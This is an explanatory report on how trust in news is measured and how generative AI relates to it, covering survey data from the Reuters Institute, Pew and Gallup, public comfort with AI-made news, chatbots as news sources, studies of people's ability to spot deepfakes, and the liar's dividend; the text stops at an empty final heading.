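# Public trust in news and information in the age of generative AI

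## How trust in news is measured and where it stands

Trust in news is people's readiness to accept what journalists report without checking it. Pollsters have tracked it for decades, and in the United States it was falling well before late 2022, when generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) came into wide use. Newsrooms now use the technology to draft, translate and illustrate stories, and forgers use it to make pictures and recordings of things that never happened. A growing minority of people also get news from AI chatbots, meaning standalone conversational systems such as ChatGPT or Gemini, not the AI answers inside search engines. It is hard to establish whether any of this has changed people's trust, partly because "trust in news" can refer to several different measurements.

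### The questions and the samples

The best-known international figure for trust in news comes from the *Digital News Report*, which the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford publishes every year. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I think you can trust most news most of the time" on a five-point scale. The figure is the share who agree, strongly or mildly. People who choose the midpoint do not count as trusting, so a figure of 37% does not mean that the other 63% distrust the news.

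The statement does not define "news", so one respondent may be thinking of the evening bulletin, another of whatever appeared on their phone that morning, and another of outlets they dislike on principle and never read. The Reuters Institute uses a different question for named outlets, which *United States* (2026), a country page of the report, gives in full. Respondents rate about 15 brands from 0 ("not at all trustworthy") to 10 ("completely trustworthy") and skip any they have not heard of. A rating of 6 or more counts as trust, and a 5 counts as neither trust nor distrust. Questions about platforms differ again, because a social network or a chatbot carries the work of many publishers mixed with material from people who are not journalists, and a chatbot also rewrites what it carries.

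There is therefore no contradiction in rating the local paper at 8, distrusting most of a social media feed, and disagreeing that one can trust most news. *Local news outperforms network brands' trust levels* (2026), NewscastStudio's account of the Institute's brand data, reports that local television news had a trust score of 56% in the United States in 2026. In the same survey, 25% of Americans agreed that one can trust most news.

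For the 2026 report, the polling company YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people online in January and February, about 2,000 in each of 48 markets. It filled quotas for age, gender and region and weighted the results to census or industry data. The respondents come from panels that people choose to join, so a sample can match a country's age structure but differ from its population in interest in news or ease with the internet. The Reuters Institute does not treat year-on-year changes of 2 percentage points or less as meaningful. By the formula for random samples, which applies only roughly to quota samples, chance alone produces differences of up to 3 points in 19 comparisons out of 20 when each year's sample has 2,000 people and about 40% agree. A 3-point change is therefore borderline in one market but far too large to be chance across all 48.

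The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, covers only the United States in its main trust series but uses a sounder sampling method. It recruits its American Trends Panel by drawing home addresses at random. People cannot volunteer, and almost every adult has a known chance of selection, which makes a margin of error meaningful.

### The 2026 results

Trust in news fell to 37% in 2026 after three years at 40%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). That is the lowest level since the Institute began measuring it in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets surveyed, with the sharpest declines in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. In the United States, it fell 5 points from the previous year to 25%, a record low for the country.

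Ratings of individual news brands changed much less. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says in the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* that people largely continue to trust the providers they know best. But in the United States, Fox News and CBS News each lost 10 points, and NewscastStudio found lower scores for most of the national outlets in the survey. Local television slipped from 59% to 56%, and local newspapers went from 55% to 53%, a change too small to be meaningful under the Institute's rule.

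Trust also depends heavily on the channel. The Reuters Institute puts trust in news on search engines at 32%, on social media at 22% and from AI chatbots at 20%. The trust gap, the difference between trust in news overall and trust in news from social media or chatbots, is 15 points for social media and 17 for chatbots. That 2-point difference is too small to rank chatbots below social media. Only 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, so the chatbot figure mostly reflects the opinions of people who don't use one for news.

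### How trust can fall when nobody changes their mind

Overall trust in news has fallen even though trust in individual news brands has held steady. The Reuters Institute attributes this to people getting more of their news through channels they trust less, which lowers the overall figure. In 2026, for the first time, social media and video networks overtook both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news.

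An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that 45% of people trust the news they get directly from news organisations and 22% trust the news they get on platforms, and that overall trust is the average of the two, weighted by how much news comes through each. With 60% of news coming directly and 40% through platforms, overall trust is

0.60 × 45 + 0.40 × 22 = 35.8%.

If the mix moves to half and half, it becomes

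0.50 × 45 + 0.50 × 22 = 33.5%.

Overall trust has dropped by 2.3 points, although trust in each channel has not changed. The drop equals the 10-point shift in the mix of channels multiplied by the 23-point difference in trust between them.

With that invented difference of 23 points, 13% of all news use would have to move from direct sources to platforms within a year to lower trust by 3 points, and 22% would have to move to produce the American fall of 5 points. The Reuters Institute describes the latest yearly increases in online and social media news use in the United States as slight. A shift to platforms may well explain some of the American decline, but it is hard to see how it could explain most of it. Respondents rated Fox News and CBS News by name, so the losses at both point to real changes of opinion.

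The argument also assumes that people answer the general question about trust by averaging over the news they see. They may instead be thinking of a dispute between a politician and a broadcaster. A proper test would follow the same people for several years and compare those who moved to platforms for news with those who kept their old habits. The *Digital News Report* uses a new sample each year, so it cannot test the argument this way.

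### Politics and institutions

Political attacks on journalists are another of the report's explanations. In the Philippines, where trust fell by 10 points, the most of any market, *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall* (Chua, 2026) lists deep political divisions and sustained attacks on the media alongside a continuing move to social media, video platforms, creators and AI tools. Because these factors were all present at once, the national figure cannot show how much each contributed to the fall. For the United States, the Reuters Institute describes lawsuits by President Trump against the BBC and the *New York Times*, new restrictions on reporters at the Pentagon, and a change of ownership at CBS that brought in a new editor-in-chief. Some of the institute's other examples, such as threats of prosecution over reports of a fighter jet shot down in April, came after the interviews and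 cannot have influenced the answers.

The report also points to falling trust in institutions of every kind. In *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low*, Saad (2026) reported for the polling company Gallup that Americans' average confidence in national institutions was below 30% for the fifth year running. This long period of low confidence can help explain why trust in news is also low, but it does less to explain a sudden drop in one of those years.

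### Why American surveys seem to disagree

*Rising news trust creates opportunity for premium publishers* (Price, 2026), written for the trade body Digital Content Next in November 2026, reported that Americans trusted news organisations more than they had a year before. In June, the Reuters Institute had announced that American trust in news was at a record low. Price's figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026), a survey of 5,193 adults between 14 and 20 September 2026. It found that 62% had at least some trust in the information they get from national news organisations, up from 56% in September 2025. The share rose from 70% to 75% for local news organisations and barely changed for social media sites, from 37% to 38%.

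Question wording explains most of the gap between 62% and 25%. Pew counts everyone who answers "a lot" or "some", and "some" requires little trust. It also asks specifically about news organisations, which excludes influencers and anonymous posts. A poll by AP-NORC and USAFacts a few weeks earlier used a stricter threshold of "a great deal" or "quite a bit". Radcliffe and Burton (2026) report in *Maybe America's trust problem isn't as dire as it looks* that 22% of respondents trusted national television news that much, and that no source of information exceeded 27%.

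| Source of the figure | What counts as trust | Dates (2026) | Level | Change on the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute | Agreeing that one can trust most news most of the time | January–February | 25% | −5 |
| Pew Research Center | "A lot" or "some" trust in information from national news organisations | 14–20 September | 62% | +6 |
| Gallup | "A great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the mass media | 1–17 September | 33% | +5 |
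| AP-NORC/USAFacts | Trusting national television news "a great deal" or "quite a bit" | 29 July–10 August | 22% | not available |

The survey dates explain more than the question wording about why trust fell in the Reuters series but rose in Pew's. The Reuters comparison runs from early 2025 to early 2026. Pew Research Center has no reading for early 2026, but its figure for national news organisations fell from 67% in March 2025 to 56% that September, so its series also fell steeply within the Reuters interval. Pew's rise is measured from that September low. Measured from March 2025, its figure is down 5 points, the same as Reuters. American trust most likely fell during 2025 and partly recovered in 2026, after YouGov had finished the Reuters interviews. The difference in sampling probably affects the levels of trust more than the direction of change, because each organisation used the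 same kind of sample in both years.

Gallup's polling supports the idea of a recovery. It asks how much trust people have in the mass media "when it comes to reporting the news fully, accurately and fairly". *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the share answering "a great deal" or "a fair amount" rose from a record low of 28% in September 2025 to 33% a year later. The 2025 poll had a margin of error of 4 points, so a 5-point rise would be weak evidence on its own, but Pew also found a rise in September 2026 with a much larger sample, which makes Gallup's result more credible. However, a separate Gallup question found record-low confidence in television news and newspapers as institutions in the first half of June 2026, according to *Public Confidence in TV News and Newspapers at Record Lows, Gallup Finds* (Bannister, 2026), published by the conservative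 site NewsBusters. Either the recovery came late in the summer or confidence in an institution is a different attitude from trust in its reporting.

The two September polls differ on whose trust rose. Gallup's increase came from Republicans, who went from 8% to 22% while Democrats stayed at about 50%. Pew found modest increases in both parties, from 44% to 50% among Republicans and from 69% to 73% among Democrats. Pew Research Center's *Republicans have become more likely since 2024 to trust information* (2025) noted that an earlier rise, in March 2025, was largely among Republicans and coincided with President Trump's return to office.

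### What these trends can reveal about AI

None of these series isolates an effect of AI. Chatbots and image generators reached nearly every country at about the same time, so there is no comparable population without them. Their spread also coincided with the move to platforms and with the political conflicts described above. Even if chatbot users were found to trust news less, the cause would be unclear, because people who already distrust news organisations may be more likely to turn to chatbots.

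The timing gives little support to the idea that AI drove trust down. In Pew Research Center's series, trust in national news organisations fell from 76% in 2016 to 58% in June 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, although changes in question wording make the early figures less comparable. Trust was 61% in August 2022, the last reading before ChatGPT, and is 62% in the latest. Between those readings it rose to 67% and then fell 11 points within six months, which steady growth in AI use would not easily explain. The international figure held at 40% through the first three years of mass chatbot use before it dropped. AI could still have lowered trust if something else was raising it at the same time. To detect such an effect, researchers have to randomly assign who sees AI content, a label or a warning, and then compare the groups.

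Such experiments also need an outcome that trust surveys do not provide. Lower trust is a loss when the news is accurate and a gain when it is fabricated. Researchers therefore show people individual items, some true and some false, ask how far they believe each one, and calculate

discernment = average belief in true items − average belief in false items.

General scepticism is lower belief in both true and false items. Suppose a group rates true items at 70 out of 100 and false ones at 40, so that its discernment, the gap between the two ratings, is 30. If a warning about fakes lowers the ratings to 60 and 30, the group has become more sceptical but its discernment is still 30. If the ratings change to 70 and 25 instead, discernment rises to 45 and belief in true items is unchanged. If they fall to 50 and 35, the group believes everything less and its discernment halves to 15. A fall in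 trust in news from 40% to 37% is compatible with all three outcomes, because people who answer the trust question are not judging any particular story.

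## What people accept from AI in making and delivering news

Since 2024, the Reuters Institute has run a separate survey on what people would accept from a newsroom that uses AI, which general questions about trust do not cover. It surveys about 2,000 online panel members in each of Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents say how comfortable they are with news made in four ways, ranging from entirely by AI to entirely by a human journalist.

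### The comfort gap

In June and July 2025, 12% of people across six countries were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*. The share was 21% for news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a human. The comfort gap between entirely human-made and entirely AI-made news was 50 percentage points.

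The share of people comfortable with news made by AI rises by only 9 percentage points when a human oversees the machine. It rises another 22 points when a human is in charge, and a further 19 when no AI is used. A newsroom whose journalists write the stories and use AI for small jobs therefore still loses a good deal of approval. Even for entirely human-made news, 38% of people did not say they were comfortable. Some of them may dislike the news whoever makes it, and others may have no strong feelings.

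The gap between comfort with entirely human-made news and entirely AI-made news widened between 2024 and 2025 because comfort with human-made news rose from 58% to 62%. Comfort with entirely AI-made news was 12% in 2026, the same as in 2024 (Coats, 2026, *Audiences Still Want Humans Behind the News, Reuters Finds*). *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026) reports comfort levels of 67% for human-made news and 19% for AI-made news with human oversight. On these figures, the gap between human-made and entirely AI-made news has grown to 55 points.

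The 2026 averages cover nine countries, however, because the survey now includes Australia, Finland and Norway. If comfort with human-made news had stayed at 62% in the original six, an average of 77% in the three newcomers would be enough to produce the new figure:

(6 × 62 + 3 × 77) ÷ 9 = 67.

An average of 77% is high but possible. Some of the latest widening could come from the change in the mix of countries, because Denmark had one of the two widest comfort gaps in 2025 and its Nordic neighbours may well resemble it. Whatever the mix, the fall from 21% to 19% for AI with oversight is too small to count under the Institute's 2-point rule.

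Growing familiarity with AI has not made people more willing to accept it in newsrooms. In the original six countries, the share using a standalone AI system every week rose from 18% in 2024 to 34% in 2025 and 51% in 2026, while comfort with fully AI-made news did not change. Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) reports in *Flest betaler for KI i Norge* that Norwegians are the most likely of the nine nations to have paid access to AI services, yet are strongly sceptical of AI journalism. Younger people are more comfortable with AI-led news than older people are, but in 2025 they too preferred human-made news. The gap was smallest in Japan and Argentina and widest in the United Kingdom and Denmark.

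### Tasks and subjects

"Some help from AI" can mean anything from a spellchecker to an invented newsreader, and people distinguish sharply between them. In the 2025 survey, the Reuters Institute asked about individual tasks:

| Task given to AI | Share comfortable, six countries |
|---|---|
| Editing spelling and grammar | 55% |
| Translating into other languages | 53% |
| Writing a headline | 41% |
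| Rewriting an article for different people | 30% |
| Creating a realistic image when no photograph exists | 26% |
| Creating an artificial presenter or author | 19% |

The Institute describes this as a preference for AI work behind the scenes over AI work that the audience sees directly. That fits most of the list, but more people accept AI translation than AI headlines, even though readers of a translated article see AI's work in every sentence. Alternatively, people may mind AI less when a human has already done the reporting and writing and AI only corrects or converts the result. An AI image of a scene that nobody photographed has no such original. The survey results do not show which explanation is right, because most of the tasks at the top of the table fit both.

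Attitudes to these tasks barely changed between 2024 and 2025. Only comfort with headlines, which was 38% in 2024, moved by more than 2 points. Over the same year, people became more likely to think that journalists regularly use AI for each task, with the figure for editing grammar rising from 43% to 51%. These guesses roughly match their preferences, since they think journalists often use AI to edit grammar and rarely use it to present the news (20%). Few people can know how newsrooms use AI. In 2025, 60% said they did not regularly see features such as AI summaries or chatbots on news sites, so many were judging practices they had never knowingly come across.

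People's comfort with AI in news also depends on the subject. The Institute's 2024 survey found more comfort with AI in soft news, such as arts and lifestyle, than in coverage of politics and international affairs. According to IBC, a broadcasting trade organisation, that year's *Digital News Report* also found the most suspicion about subjects such as politics and war, and 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that discomfort in the 2026 survey was especially high for commentary and opinion. Fear of factual errors can explain the caution about war reporting, but it explains less of the resistance to AI-written opinion. Readers may want a column to come from a person who holds the view it expresses.

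### What people expect AI to do to news

The Reuters Institute also asked people to compare news produced mostly by AI, with some human oversight, with news produced entirely by a human journalist. It scored each quality by subtracting the share who expected AI news to have less of it from the share who expected it to have more. In 2025 the scores were +39 for being cheap to make, +22 for being up to date, −8 for transparency and −19 for trustworthiness. The Institute notes that people expect publishers to benefit more than audiences. People in Japan and Argentina were more optimistic about most qualities and people in the United Kingdom were more pessimistic, but the qualities ranked in much the same order everywhere. Simon and colleagues found in 2026 that people still expected AI to make news cheaper to produce, less transparent and less trustworthy.

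People are more pessimistic about AI in news than in many other sectors. When the Institute asked in 2025 whether AI would improve people's dealings with various sectors, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 29% to 22% on average, with clear leads for healthcare, science and search engines. Pessimists outnumbered optimists only for the news media, governments and politicians. Low expectations of AI in news therefore partly reflect what people already think of the news media. In the 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues traced the pessimism about such sectors to a belief that they are dishonest.

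Americans are also pessimistic about the longer term. In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, about half of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on the news people get over the next 20 years, while one in ten expected a positive one. The survey also found that 59% expected fewer jobs for journalists. Opinion was more divided on quality, with 41% saying AI would write a news story worse than a journalist would, 19% saying better and 20% saying about as well. Nearly four in ten therefore thought AI could at least match a journalist at writing a story, far more than the share of people in the Reuters surveys who are comfortable with AI-made news. The questions and samples differ, but the contrast suggests that doubts about competence are only part of the objection.

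News organisations usually answer such worries by promising that a human will check whatever AI produces. But only 33% of respondents in the 2025 six-country survey thought that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it. The share ranged from 25% in the United Kingdom to 44% in Argentina, and was much higher among people who strongly trust the news (57%) than among those who strongly distrust it (19%).

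This may be why oversight adds so little comfort to AI-made news. A promise of human checking can reassure only people who expect the newsroom to keep it, and they are mostly people who already trust journalists. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing how much comfort oversight adds among people who believe the checks happen and people who do not. If it adds equally little in both groups, people are objecting to AI authorship itself. Individual outlets have some room to earn a better reputation, since 43% of people expected large differences in how responsibly news organisations would use AI and 28% expected small ones.

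### Chatbots as a source of news

Some people ask a chatbot for news instead of going to a news outlet. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026 across the 48 markets of the *Digital News Report*, although only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. In the six countries of the separate AI survey, the share rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% and then 9%, according to Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). Overall AI use grew just as fast. In each of the three years, the number of people using AI for news was about a sixth of the number who used a standalone AI system weekly. The increase therefore came from many more people using AI, with news remaining about as popular a use as before.

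On the whole, people who use chatbots for news still follow journalism. In the 48 markets, 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who follow the news once a day. Use was also higher among the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%). Among all chatbot news users, the most common use was asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%) or a summary (34%). A third asked chatbots how reliable a news source was, so they used chatbots to evaluate journalism as well as to get it.

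Among people who use chatbots for news, 44% trust the news they get from them, against 17% of non-users. The 20% figure for the whole population confirms who counts as a user here. If users are the 10% who get news from chatbots weekly, overall trust should be

0.10 × 44 + 0.90 × 17 = 19.7%,

which matches the published figure. If the 44% applied to everyone who uses a chatbot for any purpose, a far larger group, the overall figure would be well above 20%.

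In markets where more people trust chatbots for news, more people also tend to use them. This relationship is considerably stronger for chatbots than for social media, as measured by R², the share of the variation in use across markets that a straight-line relationship with trust accounts for. The Institute attributes the difference to people choosing to ask a chatbot about the news, whereas they come across news on social media while doing something else and may keep seeing it without trusting it.

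That explanation assumes that trust comes first. But use may equally produce trust, because people who get good answers come to rely on the tool and those who get poor ones stop using it. A young population or general enthusiasm for technology could also raise both trust and use. Part of the correlation may be automatic, because each market's trust figure includes its users' answers. Suppose that 44% of users and 17% of non-users trusted chatbots in every market. Overall trust would then be 18.4% in a market with 5% users and 22.4% in one with 20%. All markets would fall on the same line, giving an R² of 1, whether trust led to use or use led to trust.

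### Why one survey finds 44% and another 72%

The 2026 AI survey found much higher trust. Simon reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted its answers, as did 75% of those who used it for factual questions and 76% of those who used it for advice. The 72% and the 44% both describe people who get news from AI, so a difference between users and non-users cannot explain the gap.

The questions differ, however. The *Digital News Report* asks about news from AI chatbots as a category, including products the respondent has never used and answers other people received. The 72% refers to answers people got themselves, from a system they had picked, to questions they had chosen to ask. Similarly, many Americans who do not agree that most news can be trusted still trust their local television station. Someone can consistently be neutral about chatbot news in general and "somewhat trust"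 the answers they get themselves.

The surveys also covered different countries at different times. The 44% comes from 48 markets in January and February, and the 72% from nine mostly wealthy countries in August and September, by which time the products had changed and more people were using them. Either difference could have affected the figure, but the surveys do not show by how much. The difference in wording seems more likely to be the main cause of the 28-point gap.

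People who come across AI answers without seeking them out trust them less. In the 2025 survey, 50% of those who had seen an AI answer in a search engine said they trusted such answers. Many said they checked answers on health or politics elsewhere. *Undersøkelse* (Estep, 2026) reports that people in Norway have high trust that stories in the country's online newspapers and news apps are true and factual. Only 17% had similar trust in social media and AI services, even though people use them to find news.

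Most users do not cite greater reliability as a reason for choosing AI. In the 2026 survey, 64% of users said they chose it for faster and easier answers, and 56% because they could interact with it in ordinary language. Only 21% said they got more reliable information from AI than from other sources. This weakens the idea that trust draws people to chatbots, but does not rule it out. The reliability option required people to rate AI above other sources, and many may simply consider it reliable enough. Fast answers would also be of little use to someone who expected them to be wrong.

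People who use AI for news can trust it highly while the wider public remains cool towards AI-made news, because users are still few. If 9% of people use AI for news and 72% of them trust its answers, trusting users make up about 6.5% of the population, roughly half the 12% who are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. People can also accept a tool that answers their own questions without accepting one that a publisher uses out of sight, possibly to save money.

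### Who gets the blame for a chatbot's mistakes

Trust in chatbots matters to news organisations because chatbots rewrite their work and sometimes get it wrong. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a test of how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Developers have since replaced the models, so this figure does not describe current chatbots.

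The BBC's accompanying research on British audiences, which is less tied to particular models, found that people blame news organisations as well as AI developers for errors in AI news summaries, even when the AI introduced them. A reader who sees a false claim next to a broadcaster's name cannot tell where it came from without opening the original story. Across the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked in 2026, only 4% of all respondents said that they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% from search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news in those markets, so a little under half of those users said they clicked through regularly. People may also overstate how often they click.

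Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. If the chatbot has made a mistake, they may discover that the outlet reported the story correctly. Users who don't click could lose trust in the outlet because of the chatbot's mistake. The BBC's findings are based on what people say about blame. An experiment that randomly varied the error and the name attached to it could test whether ratings of an outlet actually fall after such a mistake.

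## Worry about telling real from fake, and its effect on trust in real news

People can doubt an accurate story because they distrust its publisher, or because they suspect that the photograph, recording or text is fake. Generative AI has made fakes easy to produce, and some researchers fear that the suspicion will spread to genuine journalism. Surveys show that worry about fakes is common and growing, and several experiments have tested whether this worry makes people believe real news less.

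### How worried people are

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 *Digital News Report*, 62% of people said they were concerned about what is real and what is fake online, up 4 points in a year. Concern rose by at least 4 points in every Western European market surveyed, including 8 in the Netherlands and 9 in Belgium, and fell only in Brazil, by 3 points. In the United States, 51% of adults find it difficult to tell what is true in the news and 49% find it easy, according to Pew Research Center's *Many Americans say they often come across inaccurate news*, a survey of 5,153 people in August 2025.

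Neither question mentions AI, so respondents may be thinking of lying politicians, misleading headlines or coverage they consider biased. In Pew's survey, 56% of Republicans found it hard to tell what is true, compared with 45% of Democrats. That pattern looks more like ordinary distrust of news organisations than fear of AI-made images. The Reuters Institute names deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people) among the causes of the European rise, but it also names politically motivated misinformation, and the question does not cover people's reasons.

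In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a summer poll of 1,036 Americans, only 20% said it is easy to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and 9% were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable. These answers are about material that people know comes from AI, so they do not show how often people suspect AI in an ordinary news report.

Concern about fakes rose by 4 points in the same year that trust in news fell by 3, but the Philippines gives reason for caution about concluding that one caused the other. Trust fell further there than in any other market, yet concern barely moved, from 67% to 66%, according to VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking organisation. Concern there was already at a record high and may have been reducing trust for some time, but a rise in concern cannot explain the country's fall in trust that year.

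### How well people can spot AI content

Most Americans want to be able to recognise AI content but doubt that they can. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Of those surveyed, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, while 35% were somewhat confident and 53% had little or no confidence.

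A commercial poll taken a few weeks later found more confidence than Pew did. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% were at least "somewhat" confident, compared with 47% in Pew's survey when counted the same way. In November 2025, Verasight asked about video alone and found that 71% had at least some confidence, according to *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos*. The answer options had changed between the two Verasight polls, so they do not establish that confidence was rising.

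People also trust their own judgement more than other people's. Eddy, Lipka and colleagues (2026), in *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News*, found that 79% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that they would know how to check a news story, while 25% had the same confidence in others. Some of the worry about fakes may therefore be worry that other people will fall for them, which is not a reason for people to lose trust in their own news sources.

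Tests suggest that people are right to have little confidence in their ability to tell real from fake. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed 87 people 36 video clips, half of them real and half made with AI tools such as Google's Veo 3. Participants were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 79% of the clips that AI had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) tested 165 people on still images chosen to be difficult, and they were right 54% of the time. Participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) did better on everyday scenes, but poorly on AI images of less ordinary ones.

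In the test closest to normal news reading, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025, *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*) gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California, illustrated with either the original news agency photograph or an AI image of the same scene. They then asked participants whether AI had generated the picture. When the picture carried no credit or label, 47% of those who saw the real photograph said yes, as did 46% of those who saw the AI image.

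The table shows how often people judged each kind of item to be real. The last column gives the difference between the two shares. Discernment is calculated the same way, but it measures whether people can tell true items from false ones rather than real from fake. Zero means that people could not tell real items from fake ones.

| Test | Real items taken for real | AI items taken for real | Difference |
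|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, everyday images | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, video | 64% | 43% | 21 |
| *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, other images | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| Adena and colleagues, one news picture | 53% | 54% | −1 |

People may mistake real material for fake more often than they mistake fake material for real, because most of what they see is still real. If viewers of a feed with 90 real clips and 10 AI clips made mistakes at the rates in the video test, they would dismiss about 32 real clips as fake and accept about 4 AI clips as real.

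That calculation probably overstates the problem, since the participants knew they were looking for fakes. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where members pool their judgement, points out that most tests give people a fixed set of items and explicitly ask them to detect fakes. Someone scrolling through a feed inspects very little of it, so they would accept more of the fakes and reject fewer of the real clips than test participants do, unless something had made them suspicious.

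### How fakes could make people doubt real news

The worry is that as people learn that fakes can be convincing, they will become less sure what is genuine, and will then give less credence to accurate reports because any of them might be fake. This could happen even if no one is fooled by a fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, uses the term "perceived deepfakes" for this problem, in which general suspicion of AI leads people to reject genuine material. But each step doesn't have to lead to the next. For example, someone may stop believing anonymous clips but still believe the evening news.

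An early British experiment, published in 2020, is a common starting point for this argument. Researchers showed 2,005 people a fake video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. About two-thirds saw a shortened version, and the rest saw the full video, which reveals that a comedian is supplying the voice. The shortened versions did not deceive more people. About 16% of their viewers thought Obama had used the insult, compared with 17% of those who saw the full video. However, 35% to 37% of people who saw a shortened version said they did not know, compared with 28% of those who saw the full video. People who did not know also reported less trust in news on social media.

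This is good evidence that a deepfake creates uncertainty but weak evidence that it lowers trust. The researchers randomly assigned the videos, not the uncertainty. In their estimates, a short cut raised uncertainty by 0.085 (8.5 percentage points), and uncertain people scored 0.175 lower on a four-point scale of trust. Any other effect of the short cuts on trust was +0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero. The total effect was therefore about

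0.085 × (−0.175) + 0.005 = −0.010.

Average trust was almost the same whichever version people saw, differing by only a hundredth of a point. Every participant watched some form of the deepfake, so the experiment cannot show how seeing one affects trust compared with seeing none.

*Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that learning about AI can reduce belief in real news. The researchers randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to conditions that included short videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Participants then judged whether online news items were true or false. The videos made people more sceptical in general. They were more likely to call items false but no better at telling true items from false ones.

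The videos warned people about AI without teaching them how to recognise its output, which may be why they did not help. After seeing a few examples, participants in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* recognised 56% of AI images, up from 42%, and 82% of real images, up from 78%. Practice can evidently improve both kinds of judgement at once. The same training might help less with news, because knowing whether a picture is real is only part of knowing whether a story is true. A label on a single item seems too mild a warning to cause wider worry. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found no significant effect of labels on general concern about misinformation.

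People who suspect that a news picture is AI-generated may also think less of the outlet that published it. In the British news-picture experiment, people who believed the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real. They also rated the outlet as less accurate and trustworthy. Adena and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on whether people believe an image is AI-generated rather than on its actual origin.

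The causation could run the other way, since people who already have a low opinion of an outlet may be quicker to suspect its photographs. Participants also gave their opinion of the picture after deciding whether to request the newsletter, and had no "unsure" option. To address the possibility of reverse causation, the researchers used the random assignment of images and labels to estimate the effect of the belief itself. They found that it lowered ratings of the outlet but had no clear effect on newsletter requests. Even the result for ratings relies on the assumption that a label affects opinion only by changing what people believe about the picture, and some readers may simply dislike being told that an outlet uses AI. There is fairly good evidence that suspicion harms an outlet's reputation, but only weak evidence that it drives readers away.

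### The liar's dividend

Public figures can exploit doubt about what is real by dismissing true reports as fake. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit these figures gain. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, measured it in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read or watched a true report of a politician's embarrassing or offensive remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response, while others saw a statement from the politician, written by the researchers, that dismissed the report as misinformation. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

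Politicians gained support by calling written reports about them misinformation. Stressing uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), and blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even voters of the opposing party became less negative. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising or saying nothing. Its advantage over a plain denial was less clear, so part of the gain may come simply from denying the story.

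Video was much harder to dismiss. In three of four comparisons, the claim did not increase support for a politician whom participants had watched making the remarks. In the fourth, just after the 2022 midterm elections, a statement blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations.

The effect on belief in the true report was less consistent. In the last experiment, which used a clearer question, 44% of people believed that the politician had made the remarks when there was no response, compared with 35% or 36% after a claim of misinformation. The earlier experiments had found no reliable change. Trust in the media did not fall in any of the four experiments that compared the claims with no response, but only 23% to 33% of participants trusted the media to begin with, so there was limited room for it to fall.

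AI plays a smaller part in these results than the debate about deepfakes might suggest. The statements that worked best concerned written reports, which anyone could fabricate long before ChatGPT. AI matters more for video, and there the findings may be out of date. Schiff and colleagues had expected such claims to work less well against video because people think it is hard to fake. They finished their interviews in November 2022, well before tools such as Veo 3 existed, and viewers now mistake more than half of text-generated clips for real footage. A politician caught on camera today can more plausibly claim that the video is fake. Repeating the experiment with current video could show whether voters accept that claim.

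### Why fakes could help trusted outlets

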